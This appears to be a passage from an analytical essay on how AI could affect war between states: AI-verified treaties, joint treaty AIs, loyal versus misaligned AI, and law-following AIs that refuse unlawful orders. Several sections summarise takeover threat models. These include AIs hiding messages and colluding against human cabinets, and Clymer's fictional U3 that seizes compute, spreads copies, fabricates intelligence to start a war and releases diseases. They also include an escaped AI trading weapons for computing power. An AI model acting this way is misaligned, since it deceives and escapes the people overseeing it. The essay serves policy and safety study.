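Each government learns its odds without learning where the other keeps its submarines. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* gives conditions under which agents that can disclose information conditionally like this reach efficient agreements without a mediator. The governments would still have to trust the facility. A copy might smuggle out a secret, or A might supply false files. They could reduce the danger of tampering by building several identical machines, choosing one at random to use, and taking the others apart to check them. False files are harder to deal with because the copies would need independent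 evidence of what A's army can do.

AI could also help police a treaty. Suppose a treaty gives A 50. A can take 85 by secretly building a forbidden weapon, but if B finds out in time, they fight a war worth 40 to A. Cheating is worthwhile unless inspectors have at least a 78% chance of catching it. If human inspectors would catch 60% of violations, A will cheat. If AI raised this to 90%, by comparing satellite images, electricity use and shipping records, A would do better to comply.

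The advantage disappears if A's AIs are equally good at hiding the weapon. Inspection also has to cover AIs themselves, which are easier to copy and conceal than missiles. But B can search satellite images with its own AI without having to trust A's, so this kind of inspection requires much less of the two governments than a sealed facility would.

### One AI for both countries

A and B could go further and build an AI whose goal was to carry out their treaty. Clifton calls this a "value handshake". Engineers from both countries would design the AI together, and each government would use its own AIs to search the design for hidden loyalties. The new AI would need enough power to stop either country from breaking the treaty, perhaps through control over both countries' armed AIs. If this worked, B would lose its reason for preventive war.

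Handing power to a joint AI is dangerous. The AI can't protect anyone until it has power, and once it has enough to restrain both governments, neither can easily correct a mistake. The country with better AI researchers might make the AI loyal to itself in a way the other couldn't detect. If one country hosted all the AI's computers, it could try to seize them. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* holds that only democratic procedures could get everyone affected to accept the outcome. That may be too strict for a border treaty between governments, but a treaty AI with power over both armies would need wide support.

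An AI mediator that both sides trust may still serve them badly if it has learned to pursue the wrong goal. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) includes a fictional story about software that neighbouring governments use to negotiate treaties. Its developers train it to increase use of the product, assuming that people will use a good mediator more. The software learns to settle small disputes in ways that please the officials involved, while making the agreements between their governments ever more complicated. The governments become dependent on it, trade declines, and wars gradually become more frequent.

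An AI with several principals also has to decide how much weight to give each of them. Critch and Russell (2017) prove in *Servant of Many Masters* that fixing these weights in advance can be inefficient when the principals hold different beliefs. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

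If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get a utility of 20. The robot could instead promise the whole cake, which each values at 30, to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice is 90% sure the cake is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green, so each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this promise before they see the cake, although neither cares about the colour itself. A robot that maximised a fixed weighted sum of their utilities could not offer them both 27.

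In general, the efficient AI multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal gave to what the AI observes. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice gave a red cake a probability of 0.9 while Bob gave it 0.1. If the cake is red, the ratio of their weights becomes nine to one. After three such independent observations, all in Alice's favour, it would be 729 to one. The AI therefore gives more and more weight to the principal whose beliefs predict better.

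Rival governments could find joint ownership of an AI attractive if the contract gives more influence to whichever side's predictions prove more accurate, since each expects to be proved right. Critch and Russell hope that shared AI systems will give nations an alternative to racing to build separate ones. They also point out that the principals must be willing to uphold the contract once they know whose predictions were better. A country that has lost nearly all its influence over the joint AI may prefer to fight.

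Whether a loyal AI fights depends partly on what the two sides are betting on. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting over it. They agree that A would have an 85% chance of winning a war if its new air defences passed a trial, and 35% if they failed. A is 90% sure that they will pass, while B puts the chance at 30%. A therefore thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, and B thinks A's chance is 50%. After subtracting the losses from fighting, A expects 70 from war and B expects 40, so no fixed division of 100 satisfies both. But they could agree that A gets 80 if the defences pass and 40 if they fail, with B getting the rest. A expects 76 from this deal and B expects 48, so both prefer it to war.

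The deal also holds after the trial. If the defences pass, B gets only 20 but expects 5 from a war. If they fail, A gets 40 and expects 25 from a war. A bet on the price of oil would be much riskier, because if B lost and was left with 20, it would still expect 40 from fighting. A joint AI could keep the peace more reliably if it never shifted weight so far that either country would expect to do better by fighting, even if this made the outcome less efficient.

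The theorem also assumes that each principal knows what the other really believes. Governments have reasons to lie about their beliefs, so the joint AI would have to solve the problem of private information before it could assign the right weights.

### Would the tools come in time?

Clifton gives three reasons why advanced AIs might still fight. Early AIs may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can design trustworthy successors or examine each other's inner workings. Governments may be able to build more transparent AIs but fear falling behind while they do it. And some facts, such as exactly how willing a large country is to fight, may always be too complicated to prove.

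The first of these dangers looks realistic. AIs can already break into computer systems, but A and B have no established way to prove to each other what all their military AIs will do. The theory is advancing, and Duclaux and colleagues have checked many of its proofs by computer, but applying it is harder. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given plenty of background material, though they help with some parts of the research.

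Early decisions could also permanently rule out some tools. Developers might sensibly guard against misalignment by forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval. But if a war killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any humans. A cabinet might reasonably hesitate, because an AI could misuse the exception, and a rival might find it harder to trust an AI that could change its goals without approval. Approving a surrogate goal in advance would avoid some of this difficulty, and it might be necessary, since surrogate goals may work only if an AI has them before it makes other commitments.

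The tools that require the least trust could arrive first. A's cabinet can use its own AI to look for better deals without B's permission, and each country can search satellite images for itself. Sealed inspections require cooperation on hardware, and a treaty AI requires both governments to give up power they may never get back. If making its AIs open to inspection would delay A by six months, A may refuse unless B accepts a similar delay. The two countries would then need to agree on the delay, in terms people could check themselves, before their AIs could help them reach a better agreement.

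## Human-AI coalitions compared with AI takeover

So far, the AIs of A and B have mostly served their own cabinets. Many AI safety researchers worry more about an AI takeover, in which AIs pursuing their own goals seize control of humanity. We therefore have to weigh any extra risk of war from loyal AIs against the takeovers their loyalty might prevent.

If countries A and B use loyal AIs to fight each other, each is a mixed coalition, meaning a group of humans and AIs that acts together against other such groups. The table compares this kind of war with an AI takeover.

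| | War between mixed coalitions | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Who fights | Humans and AIs on both sides | AIs against humanity, perhaps with human helpers |
| What starts it | A dispute that the principals fail to settle | AIs that want power and expect to succeed in taking it |
| Effect of obedience | Lets leaders carry out an attack | Prevents a takeover, as long as the AIs stay obedient |
| Warning signs | Failed talks, arms build-ups, troop movements | AIs that deceive testers, evade monitoring or copy themselves |
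| How bad it could be | Anything from a border clash to nuclear war or lasting tyranny | Permanent loss of human control, possibly extinction |
| What helps | Treaties, forces that can survive a first strike, checks on leaders | Alignment research, monitoring, limits on what AIs can access |

Some warnings about obedient AI are warnings about misalignment. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) argues that obedience may be more dangerous than rebellion, but its examples are AIs that follow an instruction too literally, like a genie that brings about world peace by eliminating one side. An AI that destroyed B to end the dispute would not be intent-aligned unless A's cabinet wanted B destroyed.

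A war would usually give more warning than an AI takeover. Satellites can photograph troops, but an AI planning to seize power has good reason to behave well until it is strong enough to succeed. The surprise attack that Herd warns about would be an exception.

People also disagree about whether an AI takeover is likely. The usual argument is that power helps with almost any goal, so an AI with the wrong goals would seek it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that one would also have to show that the AI cared so little about the consequences that it would completely disempower humanity to get power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence, which concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that such power-seeking posed a large existential risk or that it posed none. People do start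 wars, but it is also uncertain how much loyal AIs would add to that danger.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces, counts a global takeover among the worst catastrophes, whether by AIs or by a group of humans who use AI to seize power illegitimately. That group could include Anthropic employees. Forethought describes AI-enabled coups and AI takeovers as nearly the same sequence of events with different winners.

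A war over a province would be far milder than either, unless it escalated or the winner used its AIs to rule permanently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power is not a catastrophe in itself. One has to explain how it becomes harmful and why nobody can correct it. Loyal AIs are part of the explanation, since a victorious leader would no longer need the officials and soldiers who might have resisted.

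### Does it matter who is in charge?

Writers on AI risk usually separate misuse, in which people use AIs to do harm, from misalignment, in which AIs themselves decide to do harm. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo (2024) suggested dropping the distinction because, once AIs are agents, a person misusing one will tell it to carry out a task on its own. The AI will then behave much as it would if the plan were its own.

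Ngo argues that the technical defences overlap as well:

- Monitoring AIs for disobedience requires much of the same equipment as monitoring their users.
- An AI that behaves well until it decides to rebel is hard to detect for the same reasons as an AI with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour.
- An AI that secretly sends another AI a message to make it misbehave is doing much the same thing as a person who writes a prompt to defeat its safeguards.

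Ngo would replace both terms with "misaligned coalition", meaning a group of humans and AIs trying to grab power illegitimately. Terrorist groups and law-breaking corporations could qualify. He thinks people defending against such a coalition usually don't need to know whether its humans or its AIs are in charge.

The size of the coalition often matters more. If we mainly fear that terrorists will use AI to make biological weapons, we should not release the most capable models publicly. But Ngo thinks that militaries have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, and a state will have capable AIs whether or not anyone releases them. Against a state, public release might help the defenders.

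To see where the proposal fails, suppose A's police discover that a general and a military AI have been diverting money, buying robots and breaking into ministries' computers. For the first few hours, it hardly matters whether the general or the AI is in charge, because either way the police should freeze the accounts, seize the robots and disconnect the AI.

After that, it matters a great deal whether the general or the AI is in charge. If the general is, arresting him may end the plot, and other copies of the AI are probably still loyal to the officers they serve. If the AI is in charge and has deceived the general, arresting him achieves little, and A has to suspect every copy, including those that guard the border with B.

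Suppose that switching off every copy would do A 20 units of harm, because B might attack. Leaving them on would do 100 units of harm if the AI is in charge and none if the general is. If there is a 30% chance that the AI is in charge, leaving the copies on does an expected 30 units of harm, so A should switch them all off. But if investigators could first find out who was in charge, A would have to switch the copies off only 30% of the time, which would reduce the expected harm to 6. Ngo says only that the distinction is unnecessary most of the time, so this exception doesn't refute him. The exception is important, though, because it arises when a government has to decide whether it can still trust its own AIs.

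Ngo's definition also leaves out an ordinary war between A and B. If both governments took office lawfully and their parliaments approved the war, neither is grabbing power illegitimately under its own laws. One could stretch the definition to cover A's invasion, since the UN Charter forbids conquest, but it still wouldn't cover B's defence, or a war that each side believed the other had started. The two governments would have to reach a settlement, since police can't arrest them as they could a terrorist group.

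### Bargaining with disloyal AIs

Humans and AIs with conflicting goals might also prefer a settlement to a war. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's bargaining model to AIs that have different goals from humans, can reason strategically and are roughly as powerful as humans. It excludes much stronger AIs because the model stops working when one side would lose almost nothing by fighting. The analysis therefore has little bearing on a takeover by a superintelligence, but it does suggest how a war could start before AIs become that strong.

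Goldstein thinks humans and AIs are especially likely to disagree about who would win. AI abilities are hard to measure, and nobody knows how to convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of victory. Humans and AIs have never fought a war, and weapons that kill people may be useless against software. Some people may also assume that AIs can only be docile servants, and so put humans' chance of winning at 100%. If the dispute is over something worth 100, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins, these people would offer the AIs at most 10. AIs that put their own chance at 40% would want at least 30.

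Much of this applies to A and B too. Neither knows how well the other's AIs would perform in battle, and a war between AI armies would have no precedent. But A's cabinet at least knows that B's cabinet can fight back. If the two countries' AIs analyse evidence in similar ways, their forecasts may also be closer to each other than human and AI forecasts would be.

The balance of power between humans and AIs would probably keep shifting. AIs improve as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and they may eventually improve themselves. Humans would have little reason to trust a bargain with AIs that would soon be much stronger. Some compromises would also shift the balance. Accepting an off switch would weaken the AIs in every later negotiation, and letting AIs improve themselves, even within limits, would weaken humans.

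This is a danger between countries A and B mainly when one country's AIs become more capable than the other's. If both countries' AIs became ten times more capable, the balance of power between AIs and humanity would change enormously, but the balance between the countries might hardly change.

Goldstein's other main concern is that a war between humans and AIs would be hard to limit. He uses the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, an obvious stopping place that both sides can recognise without discussing it. A coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons can be a focal point. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side shows restraint, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore benefits from restraint only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to show restraint too.

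Focal points can create that confidence, but many of them depend on each side having something similar that the other can spare. AIs may have no civilians, cities or prisoners. A and B have all three, so this concern applies least to them. It still arises when their machines fight each other, because there is no settled convention on whether destroying a data centre is more like bombing a factory or attacking a city, and the data centre may itself be in a city.

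Some of Goldstein's remedies would help prevent both kinds of war. Better measurement of AI abilities would reduce disagreement about the odds of winning, and a cap on the growth of those abilities would limit shifts in power. But he also suggests giving each AI a strong national identity, so that it sees itself as part of an existing state instead of a new government of AIs. An AI devoted to A would be less likely to join an AI rebellion but might be more willing to fight B.

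### Where the battle lines would run

Goldstein's analysis puts humans on one side and AIs on the other, although he allows that the AIs might be only loosely organised. According to the online introduction to *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, an exchange between Matthew Barnett and Wei Dai, two writers on AI, partly inspired the paper. Barnett thinks future wars are more likely to have humans and AIs on both sides.

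AIs can differ from one another in what they want, as people do. A conflict could therefore divide them by country, company or ideology, and the division between humans and machines might not matter most. An AI that escaped from a laboratory in one country might find its best ally in another country's government. Different values also need not lead to war, because people with very different values already trade and live under common laws. If wars break out mainly when institutions fail, better institutions may do more for peace than AIs that share our values.

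One good reply is that many of the most capable AIs may be copies of one model, with the same goals and good reason to trust each other. Another is that AIs may find it easier to make deals with each other than with people. A third is that even if humans and AIs fought on both sides, the AIs might do nearly all the work and the fighting. The winning AIs would then have little reason to protect human allies who could no longer contribute much, unless the AIs were loyal to them.

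*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AIs could unite against us even if they disliked each other. In its analogy, two hostile industrial nations want to colonise a tribe's land, and the tribe tries to play them off against each other. But the nations negotiate with each other constantly and with the tribe only occasionally, so one nation can always make the other a better offer than the tribe does. The tribe loses everything, although the two nations hate each other more than they hate the tribe.

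The essay adds that AIs might hide messages in ordinary text, inspect each other's code, or build a joint successor that pursues a mixture of their goals. Loyal AIs could use the last two methods to make peace between A and B, but disloyal AIs could also use them to conspire against both cabinets.

A reader of the essay replied that AIs with at least some loyalty to humanity would band together and the others would form a rival coalition, like the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War. Colonial history is mixed too. European empires divided much of Africa by treaty, but Britain and France fought each other in North America, each with local allies.

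The essay assumes that nobody has aligned the AIs. AIs loyal to A's cabinet would have no reason to join a conspiracy against it. Barnett's scenario therefore becomes more likely as intent alignment improves, because divisions among AIs will more closely follow existing divisions among people.

### When alignment helps the attacker

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) conclude in *Misalignment or misuse?* that there is a trade-off between the risks of misaligned and aligned AGI. A misaligned AGI might seize power from everyone, while an aligned one would let its operators do so. They don't consider this a strict dilemma, because some forms of alignment could reduce the risk of a takeover without making misuse more likely.

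Developers could align an AI with everyone it might affect, so that every group's interests count. This is unlikely if, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts, states demand AIs that serve national interests rather than humanity's.

Whether an AI would help its principal start a war also depends on whether its goals change when the principal's do. Suppose A builds an AI that shares the current cabinet's wish for peace. If the AI's goals stay fixed, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call static alignment, it won't help a later cabinet fight a war of conquest. An AI with dynamic alignment would adopt the new cabinet's goals and help with the invasion. Static alignment makes misuse harder, but it carries more risk of an AI takeover, because the AI's goals and the cabinet's may come to differ. The AI Christiano describes, which keeps trying to do what its operator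 wants, is dynamically aligned.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques probably make catastrophic misuse easier. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers works for bad goals as well as good ones, and so does adjusting how it internally represents ideas such as honesty. Refusals give little protection, because A's defence ministry could cheaply train them out of any model it fully controlled.

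Robustness research, which aims to keep an AI's behaviour stable in unfamiliar situations, may be an exception because it doesn't directly give anyone a way to install new goals. But a perfectly robust AI would be harder to correct if its original goals were bad.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* distinguishes a corrigible AI, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows anyone's instructions, even malicious ones. This distinction matters less for war between A and B than for misuse by thieves and terrorists, because A's cabinet is a legitimate principal, so even a corrigible AI would defer to it.

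Better judgement in AIs can also reduce the risk of war while increasing the risk of takeover. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) observes that researchers who fear a takeover worry about AIs that are too capable, so they may object to proposals to improve AIs' behaviour in society by making them more competent. An AI that understood B's politics well could keep A out of a war over a harvest convoy, but if it were misaligned, it might use the same understanding to manipulate both governments.

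Whether alignment is still worth having depends on how much it changes each risk and how bad each outcome would be. Suppose, using invented figures, that alignment cuts the chance of a takeover from 10% to 2% but raises the chance of a major war from 5% to 15%. The sum of the two chances rises from 15% to 17%. But if a takeover would kill everyone and the war would kill one person in ten, expected deaths fall from 10.5% of humanity to 3.5%. On these figures, alignment would increase expected deaths only if the war killed more than 80% of humanity.

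Governments can also choose measures that reduce both risks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest slowing races between firms or states, having outsiders assess AIs before release, making developers liable for harm their AIs cause, and requiring developers to know who their customers are. They find that such social measures seldom reduce one risk by increasing the other. Releasing powerful models publicly is harder to judge, since it helps independent safety researchers and keeps a few people from controlling everything, but also gives more people the chance to do harm. For A and B, slowing the race probably matters most, while checks on customers would do little to stop a government that owned its AIs.

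### War as a reason to cut corners

A country at war may also use AIs that it would consider unsafe in peacetime. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, examine this possibility for civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts that do not set great powers directly against each other. They cite a count of 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most in any year since the records begin in 1946. They suggest that such wars could make people lose control of AIs in three ways:

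- Armies might put AIs into service before finishing the safety work, because any delay could help the enemy.
- Governments short of staff might give AIs more secret information, more authority and less supervision.
- Outsiders might not see that an AI in a war zone was misbehaving, might be unable to tell whether an AI or a person was responsible, or might have no safe way to reach the machines and switch them off.

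For example, suppose A has a new military AI with a 5% chance of being dangerously misaligned, and six months of testing would reduce this to 1%. If deploying a misaligned AI would do A 100 units of harm, testing prevents 4 units on average. In peacetime the delay might do only 1 unit of harm, so A runs the tests. If A is losing a war, the delay might do 10 units of harm, so A deploys the AI immediately. This calculation leaves out the harm an uncontrolled AI could do to other countries, which A's cabinet has less reason to consider.

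Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that war could also make leaders more cautious, since an unpredictable weapon might fail when it is most needed. They add that safety work may require little sacrifice of speed or ability, and that satellite images and AI could make war zones easier to observe. They are also unsure whether lesser wars would add much to the pressure that AI competition already creates. They call the link between war and loss of control their most speculative hypothesis and do not try to estimate its size, but they note that losing control of an AI is no longer purely hypothetical, citing incidents that the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI disclosed in 2026.

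Rivalry can create similar pressure before any fighting starts. In a memo dated 9 January 2026, the US Department of War (2026) set out a strategy for accelerating American dominance in military AI. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth telling commanders in the memo that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". He may not have meant "alignment" in its technical sense, but the memo clearly puts speed first. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless Unviable Defense Strategy* criticises the strategy for measuring success by how quickly the military adopts new technology rather than by its reliability.

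### An AI that exploits a war

A misaligned AI might benefit from a war between humans, or start one. In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years*, Clymer (2025) imagines a superintelligent AI called U3 that secretly gains control of its developer's computers and spreads copies of itself, some of them to rival nations. U3 fabricates intelligence to start a conventional war between major powers, then releases engineered diseases. It uses hidden factories and human recruits to outlast what remains of the world's governments.

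In an imagined scenario, a chatbot's mistake about a Chinese ship is enough to make American forces start preparing to board it. An AI trying to deceive them could make its report more convincing and supply matching evidence from several sources.

A government that is losing a war may accept help from an AI that it would refuse in peacetime, so the AI would not necessarily need to start the war. Suppose a misaligned AI escapes from A and offers B new weapons in exchange for computing power. B is losing and has a 10% chance of keeping its independence. With the AI's help, B would have a 60% chance of defeating A, but there would then be a 50% chance that the AI would seize power from B as well. Accepting therefore raises B's chance of staying independent from 10% to 30%. In peacetime, when that chance might be 95%, B would do better to refuse.

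If B accepts, what looks like a mixed coalition fighting A could turn into an AI takeover. A and B could prepare for this in peacetime by agreeing to report escaped AIs to each other and never give them computing power, but this agreement will be hard to keep once they are at war. A may truthfully warn B that its new ally is dangerous, but B will have little reason to believe the warning, because A would say the same if the AI were harmless.

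## AIs that would refuse to fight

An AI that is intent-aligned with a country's president will plan an unprovoked invasion if the president insists on one. Human soldiers and officials sometimes refuse such orders. Developers could build AIs that refuse too, but somebody would have to decide which orders the AIs should refuse and who could change those rules.

### Where to draw the line

*Law-Following AI* proposes AI agents that serve their principals loyally, but only within the law. *Law-Following AI 1* defines a law-following AI as one that is motivated to obey the law whether or not its principal wants it to. The "AI henchmen" that *Law-Following AI* warns about would also obey many laws, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid the police, but they would commit a crime if the benefit were large and the risk of getting caught were small.

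The article illustrates the difference with a story set in 2032. President Palmer is losing an election to Senator Stephens but would do better against Stephens's running mate, so she secretly orders a team of military AIs to assassinate Stephens. The order would be illegal even if the courts held that a president can't be prosecuted for it, but in that case the threat of punishment might not stop Palmer. AIs that refused to commit murder would stop her from using them to kill Stephens.

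Immunity often protects governments from lawsuits too. The article therefore proposes a legal requirement that developers build respect for the law into AI agents, at least those that exercise government power. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, add that governments should verify this before giving AI agents such power. The agents would have legal duties without the rights of legal persons. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, regards this combination as the proposal's central innovation. The agents would not have to obey every law perfectly. Core criminal and constitutional law matters most, and an AI might sometimes be allowed to take actions that could turn out to be illegal.

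A developer could choose a narrower limit. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the model specification, the document that sets out how a developer intends an AI to behave. A fully value-aligned AI would go further and judge every order by its values.

These AIs might respond to three orders as follows.

| Order from A's president | AI bound by A's law | AI that may not destroy another state's sovereignty | Value-aligned AI |
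|---|---|---|---|
| Conquer B, which has done nothing | Refuses, unless A's law permits the war | Refuses | Refuses |
| Repel an invasion by B | Helps, but refuses to commit war crimes | Helps, but will not go on to abolish B | Helps, unless it thinks the harm would be far too great |
| Bomb a base because B may be about to attack | Depends on how it handles legal doubt | Probably helps, since B would survive | Depends on its own view of the evidence and the harm |

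If A's parliament approved the conquest, A's law might permit it even though the UN Charter does not. An AI that followed treaties as well as domestic law would refuse, but A's government would have to accept AIs that put a treaty above its parliament's decision.

A ban on destroying other states would not prevent a war over the province, because B could lose the province and survive. A broader ban on violating B's territory might prevent it, but A also claims the province. The AI would have to decide who owns it, which is the question the two countries are fighting over.

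The value-aligned AI has the most freedom to refuse a bad war, but also to make a mistake. It might refuse to defend A because it thought surrender would save more lives. If it took its values from the public, as Nay proposes, it might join any war that was popular enough.

The legality of real wars is often disputed. Patell and Guest note that the Trump administration held that it did not need approval from Congress for its 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear programme, while some members of Congress disagreed. The administration justified the strikes partly as helping another country defend itself. Earlier administrations had argued that air strikes in Libya did not count as "hostilities" and that strikes in Syria fell short of war in the constitutional sense.

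A law-following AI needs a rule for when to refuse orders that might be illegal, and *Law-Following AI* leaves that rule to future research. Suppose A's AI thinks there is a 40% chance that bombing B's base would be illegal. It will bomb the base if it refuses only orders that are more than 50% likely to be illegal, but it will refuse if its limit is 20%. The lower limit would prevent more illegal wars, but it might also stop A from responding to a real attack that B had disguised as an accident.

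### Developers' rules and the Pentagon

Developers' current limits on their AIs would stop few wars between states. Anthropic's constitution for Claude warns against illegitimate seizures of power, but that warning applies more clearly to a coup in A than to an invasion of B that A's cabinet and parliament have approved. *Law-Following AI* notes that leading developers already instruct their AI agents to follow the law. That instruction also applies more clearly to the coup than to the approved invasion.

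Anthropic also limits military use through its contracts. The American military began using Claude in 2024, according to a court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work but kept bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Neither ban would prevent a war of aggression directed by people. Contracts also bind the customer rather than the AI, so they do not by themselves make the AI refuse to fight.

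In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put an "any lawful use" term in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by 3 March President Trump and Hegseth had declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

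The government argued that a supplier should not control military operations. In April, Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quoted the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, as writing that such control belongs to the president and the department. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a vital AI keeps control over its lawful uses. The worry is reasonable, since even a purely defensive army needs to know before a battle what its AIs will do. Anthropic's defenders can reply that a company is free to turn down a contract, and that the government did much more than find another supplier.

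The courts have divided over this. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the measures. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to stop using Claude but not to punish Anthropic for refusing its terms. In a separate case on 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld, 2–1, the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk.

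On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

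The military has not waited for the outcome. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the military was replacing Claude in its classified work and had begun to deploy leading models tuned for military use.

A law-following AI would refuse only unlawful uses, so in principle it would allow "any lawful use". The dispute would then be over who decides what is lawful. The department would presumably want its own lawyers to decide, but an AI that always accepted their opinion would do little to restrain a leader who could choose the lawyers.

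### Demonstrating restraint

A government might still want AIs that refuse some orders, because they could make it safer. B may attack A now if it fears that A's AIs will soon make A unbeatable. Patell and Guest consider how the United States, in A's position, could reassure its rivals. They call it "trampling" when a country uses a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival, and "restraint" when a country decides not to do so even if it has the power. They are unsure that AI will ever give anyone such power, but a rival's fear of it could be enough to cause a war.

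Restraint in this sense serves a state's own interests. Patell and Guest point out that a preventive war would be very damaging to the United States even if it won, and that the country sometimes designed its nuclear forces during the Cold War for stability instead of victory. Restraint also allows ordinary conflicts, so A could convince B that it would never destroy B and still fight B for the province.

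Two changes make A's promise hard to believe. First, power shifts toward A, so a penalty that looks large today may mean little once AI has made A rich and dominant. Second, A's intentions may change, because voters may replace a peaceful president, or the president may become more ambitious once victory is easy.

States often try to make their promises believable through costly signals, which are actions that would leave a state worse off if it didn't mean what it said. Patell and Guest examine four kinds.

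| Signal | When A pays | Example | Would it reassure B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if A breaks its promise | A public vow to respect sovereignty | Yes, if breaking the vow costs more than conquest would gain |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever A does later | Money spent on proving good intentions | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever A does | Yearly upkeep of a safeguard | No |
| Reducible cost | Now, but A recovers it by keeping its promise | Assets that a third party holds | Yes, if the assets are valuable enough |

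Sunk costs fail because an aggressive government would accept them too. Suppose that A would lose 20 in a preventive war, and that an aggressive A would gain 100 by trampling B later. A restrained A would give up as much as 20 now to avoid the war, while an aggressive A would give up as much as 120, because peace would also preserve its chance to trample B. If A spends 15 on a signal, B therefore learns nothing about which kind of government it faces.

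A penalty for breaking the promise can work without revealing A's intentions. If the penalty is at least 100, even an aggressive A gains nothing by trampling B. But A's voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an enemy, and other countries may be too weak to punish A.

Even a good signal that A is peaceful is less reassuring if A's intentions could change. Suppose B would lose 20 units of value from war now and 100 from being trampled. B will wait only if it thinks the chance of being trampled is 20% or less. So B will attack if it sees a 30% chance that A will become aggressive, even if it is sure that A is peaceful today.

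A could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could destroy them if A attacked B. This arrangement could last indefinitely, so A could not simply wait for the chips to come home before attacking. But A might still be able to reduce this penalty by seizing the chips by force, or by becoming so rich that it no longer needed them.

### Removing the option to attack

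A could go further and make trampling B impossible, or nearly so. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. A might build AIs that cannot design devastating weapons, or AIs that can but reliably refuse to. They see several difficulties:

- Developers do not yet know how to make AIs refuse reliably, and users often find ways around refusals.
- B would have to check both the AIs it knew about and whether A had others in secret data centres.
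- An AI that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons.
- An AI that refused to help trample B might help to build a successor that would.

The obvious remedy for the last problem is to build AIs that refuse to help create any successor without the same guarantee. Patell and Guest warn that this would require making AIs hard to change. Developers might then be unable to correct a dangerous mistake, and somebody could use the same method to make bad goals permanent.

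A more modest proposal is for the United States to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications of American AIs. It has already committed to this principle, for instance in the UN Charter. Adding the guarantee would signal good intentions even if officials could get around it. The signal would be stronger if the government could change the specification only in public, monitored any removal of the guarantee, and gave very few people access to models without it.

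Changes to other institutions could help. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent serious retaliation. The wording of the requirement would matter. A 2014 bill on war powers covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so an attack by machines that was over in an hour could meet neither condition.

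Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that fire only after an enemy attacks. Such a weapon would have to recognise an attack correctly while both sides had reasons to deceive it. A might fake an attack by B to unlock its own weapons, and B might hide a real attack to keep A's weapons locked. A weapon that switched itself off when it entered B's territory would be easier to trust, because it would only need to detect its own location.

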